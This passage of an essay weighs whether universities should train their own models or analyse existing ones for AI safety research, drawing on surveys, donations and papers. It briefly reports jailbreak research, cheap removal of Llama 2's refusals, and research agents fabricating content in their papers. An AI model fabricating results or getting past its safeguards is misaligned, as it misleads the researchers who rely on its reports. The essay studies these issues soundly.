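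The cluster has been more useful for work on existing models. The Center for AI Safety credits it with supporting research on automatic jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4. Another project removed most of Llama 2's refusals for a few hundred dollars. The cluster also supported research by Casper and others on latent adversarial training, which *Deep Ignorance* later used as one of its comparisons. But the center accepts new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from the funder Schmidt Sciences.

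Donations can be much larger than this. On 15 October 2026, Nvidia announced a gift of $250 million in computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists Imperial College London among the recipients, along with a research initiative that Imperial founded with Oxford and University College London. At $2 per H100-hour, $50 million a year would buy 25 million hours, enough to train four models like Apertus or do about 1,600 runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. The full five years would supply about half the H100-hours used to train Grok 4.

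The real size of the gift depends on how Nvidia prices the computing. Researchers will get the computing through Nvidia's partner companies in Britain and can't spend the gift on anything else. Nvidia describes the purpose as "agentic safety and security research", which could mean testing existing agents more than training new models. When Carrillo reported on the gift a week later, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

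## The arguments for and against leaving large-scale training to others

Academics disagree about whether universities should test existing agents or train new models, and British researchers could use Nvidia's gift for either. Some would leave large-scale training to the companies and concentrate on analysis. Others think that would give up too much, and some researchers doubt that compute is the main problem.

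### The case for analysis

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), by two professors who study AI in video games, makes the practical case for leaving large-scale training to others. It says that when OpenAI takes up an academic's topic, the academic is like a small-town shopkeeper when Walmart opens next door. It imagines a university group that raises $50,000 for cloud computing. That wouldn't cover one experiment like the one in which an OpenAI agent learned to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which needed 720 GPUs for nine days, or a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, and most experiments don't work the first time.

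Staffing is a less obvious obstacle. A PhD student needs several first-author papers within a few years, but a large training project occupies many people for months or years and produces a paper with one first author. Such a project also needs software engineers, whose work universities don't count as AI research.

Togelius and Yannakakis list thirteen options for academics with limited compute, including small models, obscure applications and ideas that theory says shouldn't work. One option is "analysis instead of synthesis", which means studying models that others have trained. An academic can look for mechanisms inside a model or keep finding ways to break it. Togelius and Yannakakis don't rank the options, and they write about AI research in general rather than safety.

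The staffing obstacle that Togelius and Yannakakis describe comes from how universities hire and promote people, so universities could remove it. They also hope that academics will pool their funding and build large open models, and the Apertus and Marin projects have since done so. The cost argument is mainly about competing with the leading companies. A group that can't match OpenAI may still be able to pre-train a pair of small models that differ in one planned way, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

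Others recommend analysis for its own sake. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) of Redwood Research compares interpretability to neuroscience and points out that psychologists also learn about people by watching what they do. He wanted more people to spend long hours with a model, make small changes to a text to see how the predictions change, and look for ordinary inputs that make the model do something strange. Someone who knows a model this well can tell interpretability researchers which behaviours are worth explaining, and can find situations where it might misbehave. One reader suggested testing this skill by predicting which tasks a model will manage before looking at the results.

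The subject is no longer neglected. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 19% of them are on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Only interpretability has a larger share, at 35%. But almost 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements, so the patient observation that Shlegeris described may still be rare. The main weakness of such observation is that detailed knowledge of one model becomes much less useful when the developer replaces that model.

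### Independence and acceleration

Academics also have no product to defend. Saurabh Bagchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* that their greatest advantage is the freedom to speak openly. Academics make their names by finding weaknesses in AI systems, while companies often forbid their staff to look for them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish.

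Working at a university doesn't guarantee the freedom to speak openly about AI companies' products. Bagchi reassures readers about academic pay by noting that many AI academics also work part-time in industry, but adds that researchers affiliated with a company often can't speak freely about its products. Companies have also donated computing credits for several of the largest outside tests. A tester's independence therefore depends on contracts and funding as well as on their main employer.

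Training more large models might also bring forward the dangers that safety researchers want to prevent, because a university that publishes its methods makes them available to every developer. Safety research can have the same effect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. It began as a safety technique and also made models more useful.

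The risk of speeding up AI is a reason to be careful about publishing, but a weak reason to prefer analysis to large-scale training. Even a training run as large as Apertus is far behind the frontier, so it does little to speed up AI unless it produces a new method. Analysis can produce new methods too. Togelius and Yannakakis expect that studying a model's mechanisms will help "someone else, with resources" to build better models.

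### The case for training at universities

In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), Stanford HAI leaders John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning argue that universities can no longer train the people the field needs. They cite reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more. They blame the shortage of such researchers on universities, which have too little compute and data and too few software engineers for students to learn to develop large models in teams. They want university research centres on several continents to share computing, data and staff.

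Companies could hire the students who learned large-scale training at public expense. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies, and warns that society may lose the expertise to govern what those companies build. Better hardware might persuade some researchers to stay, but universities can't come close to matching what companies pay. Projects such as Marin already let students work on large training runs, though few can join.

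The Stanford group also worries about secrecy. Google DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models, and it holds some papers back for six months. People who have never trained a large model are badly placed to question a company's account of what went wrong when it trained one. Training their own would help them judge whether the account is plausible, but they would still need the company's records to find out whether it is true.

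Konwinski argues that safety requires many researchers at the frontier. If AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best scientists should be studying it. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and public and philanthropic money. It would follow the example of the early internet, whose open protocols let people build on it without a company's permission.

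Neither comparison fits well. Outside investigators made flying safer by examining wreckage, records and designs, and they didn't need to build rival airliners, so the aviation example supports access more than training. Internet protocols cost almost nothing to copy, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Konwinski accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to alignment methods and tests that the companies overlook. This hope is close to the argument for analysis that needs little compute.

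A more practical objection is that analysts depend on what companies release. Bagchi thinks academic work on language models would have been much slower without open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and their developers could stop releasing new ones. Results also become outdated quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Researchers can avoid the delay by posting papers online, but a finding that a model can't do something may still not hold for the next model.

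If universities trained their own models, they would solve the first problem, because nobody could withdraw the models or hide how they were made. The second problem would remain, because a large training project takes longer than a test through an API, and the best models improve in the meantime.

### Is compute the main constraint?

The main evidence that compute matters less than people assume is the Georgetown survey, *Resource Democratization*. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, published it in 2024, but the researchers answered it in 2022. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% called talent very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute. They had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

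Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects, though the academics may have used slower GPUs. Academics were not significantly more worried than industry researchers that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade, but they were more likely to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access.

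These averages are weak evidence about the people who would train models to study safety. Concern rose with respondents' compute use and was highest among the academics who used the most. Others had arranged their work to avoid the problem. One wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The Georgetown group also received only 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people, a response rate of under 2% if it wrote to all of them. Only 120 of those who finished worked in industry.

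The group finished collecting answers a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and conditions soon changed. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the computation used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grew about sixteenfold between the survey and its publication. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that participation in the leading AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to large-scale compute. This could be partly because rich universities can afford more staff as well as more GPUs.

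Other recent evidence supports the survey's emphasis on people. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer argue that researchers' time is as scarce as money. The US National Science Foundation awarded about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%, so academics must write more proposals for each grant they win. Universities with few administrators leave more of this work to researchers.

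Free computing doesn't automatically reach the researchers who lack it. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. The Georgetown group had warned that a general subsidy could widen the gap between heavy and light users. If the group repeated its survey now, academics would probably be more worried about compute, but they might well still name talent as their main concern. The shortages of compute and talent are also connected, since the heaviest compute users were more likely to consider compute an important reason for leaving academia.

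### Publication and isolation

Some critics blame the way researchers publish and whom they talk to. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Other academics complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. A larger computing budget wouldn't fix this. Krueger also notes that some company employees have little more access to models than academics do, although many researchers believe they must join a company to do relevant work.

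Universities also have bad incentives. Togelius and Yannakakis complain that grant committees reward low-risk research on popular topics, where companies have the largest advantage. They want universities to stop requiring grants for hiring and promotion, and to reward academics for risky projects even when these fail.

Isolation would matter less if academics solved safety problems while working on something else. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a post by a PhD student, estimates how much of this happens. It starts from the share of academic AI research that is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

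relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and CS is the fraction of that work that also helps with the safety of existing systems. S is the share of research that directly studies the safety of existing systems, and SL is the fraction of that work that will also help with the safety of far more advanced systems.

If, for illustration, C is 80%, CS and S are both 5%, and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.9%, or about 800 of the roughly 90,000 academics the post counts. The post treats their work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem, so they are equivalent to about 160 people working on it. For comparison, 94 people had posted on the main forum for alignment research between late 2018 and the time of the post. If SL is only 1%, the estimate drops from 160 to 16.

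Shlegeris replied that solving the core problems probably takes people who are deliberately trying to solve them, which in effect means expecting a low SL. The post listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, but Shlegeris pointed out that it rated two contributions from the safety community in 2019 alone as more significant. Academics have since published much work aimed directly at safety, so the case for universities now depends less on accidental contributions.

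### What the companies neglect

If universities leave large-scale training to companies, they can at least choose subjects that the companies avoid. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
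| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each subject would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. A model organism does little for any of these. It could alarm the public or prompt new rules, and evidence that a company knew about a fault could count against it in court. They therefore expected companies to go on neglecting model organisms, along with interacting systems and safety by design.

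This prediction was at least partly wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since published prominent studies of models they had trained to misbehave. The count also understated what companies were doing in 2024, because it left out unpublished research and most papers whose first author worked elsewhere. For example, it missed some DeepMind work on cooperation between AI systems. Academics who choose a neglected subject can't assume companies won't start working on it later.

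Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may suit universities particularly well, since it produces publishable papers and doesn't require the largest models. But it was already the companies' second most common subject, and over a third of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* are about it. A university group that does interpretability well may still add less than it would in a less crowded field.

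The clearest gap is in research on AI products after their release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, companies had nine papers on medical uses and universities had 53. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some papers.

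Academics have neglected these subjects almost as much as companies have, although many of them need few GPUs. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. Companies hold the records of what users ask and how the products respond, and those records could expose the companies to lawsuits. *Whose Safety?* found that 0.8% of safety papers draw on systems in actual use and 0.4% audit one. More compute wouldn't provide the missing data, and neither would a university model with few users. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of these records, with privacy protections, and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements.

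### Research by AI agents

Togelius and Yannakakis thought universities couldn't support large projects, partly because universities don't reward routine engineering, but AI agents can now do much of that work. Lemire (2026), in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, expects smaller teams to win. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds because, although a tractor let one family farm more land, many families that couldn't afford one had to sell their farms.

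The companies also have these agents, and theirs are better. Chandar and Frazier report that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. That figure probably overstates the agents' independence, since according to The Rundown AI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but they also had more compute, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

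Compute could become a tighter limit as labour becomes cheaper. A student who needs two weeks to program each experiment may be able to run them all on four GPUs. If an agent can write ten experiments in a day, most of them will have to wait for a free GPU.

Evidence on whether research agents benefit from better hardware is mixed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent worked on eight research projects that needed GPUs, first on A6000 workstation cards and then on a machine with eight H100s. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments rather than by compute. It also reports substantial fabrication in the agents' papers, and that automated reviewers scored them more generously than people did.

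*AIRA_2* (2026), by contrast, describes a research agent that improved on the MLE-Bench competitions as it received more compute, though it may have remembered some of the published solutions. The two results are compatible. In a competition, an agent can try many models and keep the one with the best score, so more GPUs help directly. In open-ended research, running a badly designed experiment faster doesn't improve it. Much of the work of training a large model resembles the competitions, since developers try many settings and measure the loss. Agents may therefore help well-equipped companies most with training.

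Somebody also has to check the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gave groups of agents a subject and told them to make progress. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced notes, proofs, code and draft papers that it estimated would take months to review. Checking depends more on expert time than on GPUs, which should suit universities, but their experts are already short of time.

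Academics usually have to buy or borrow AI agents from the companies they want to study. *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027. This narrows the gap for now, but OpenAI decides what happens afterwards. *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a joint statement in which the education and research sectors ask to adapt to new technology without unnecessary disruption or extra fees. A group that has replaced its programmers with agents could lose the agents if prices rise.

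### Facts that would help settle the dispute

The two sides disagree most about whether small models are good enough for studying the causes of dangerous behaviour. If a seven-billion-parameter model learns to deceive for the same reasons as a frontier model, universities can study those reasons with training runs they can afford. If some kinds of deception appear only in much larger models, researchers who use small ones will miss them, and the case for a commons is stronger. Researchers could look for a behaviour at every size in a series such as Marin's Delphi, then check whether the trend continues in the largest open-weight models.

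The two sides also disagree about what extra computing would achieve, and surveys of academics can't settle this. Public programmes that award computing time by competition could compare groups that narrowly won it with groups that narrowly missed out. If the winners did not produce more or better safety research, the money might do more good if spent on salaries.

The value of analysis depends on what companies do next. If they stop releasing strong open-weight models, outsiders will have to study ageing ones or train their own. If they give academics the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, a university-trained model will add less. It would also help to know how often companies adopt methods from open university projects, since the worry that these projects could speed up dangerous AI depends on this.

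Finally, nobody yet knows how much compute an automated researcher needs to do good safety work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents research questions from good studies that weren't yet public, along with a cloud machine and a budget, and had experts grade the resulting papers as they would for a leading conference. Repeating this test with several budgets would show whether the papers improve with more compute. If they do, universities will fall further behind as agents take over more of the work.
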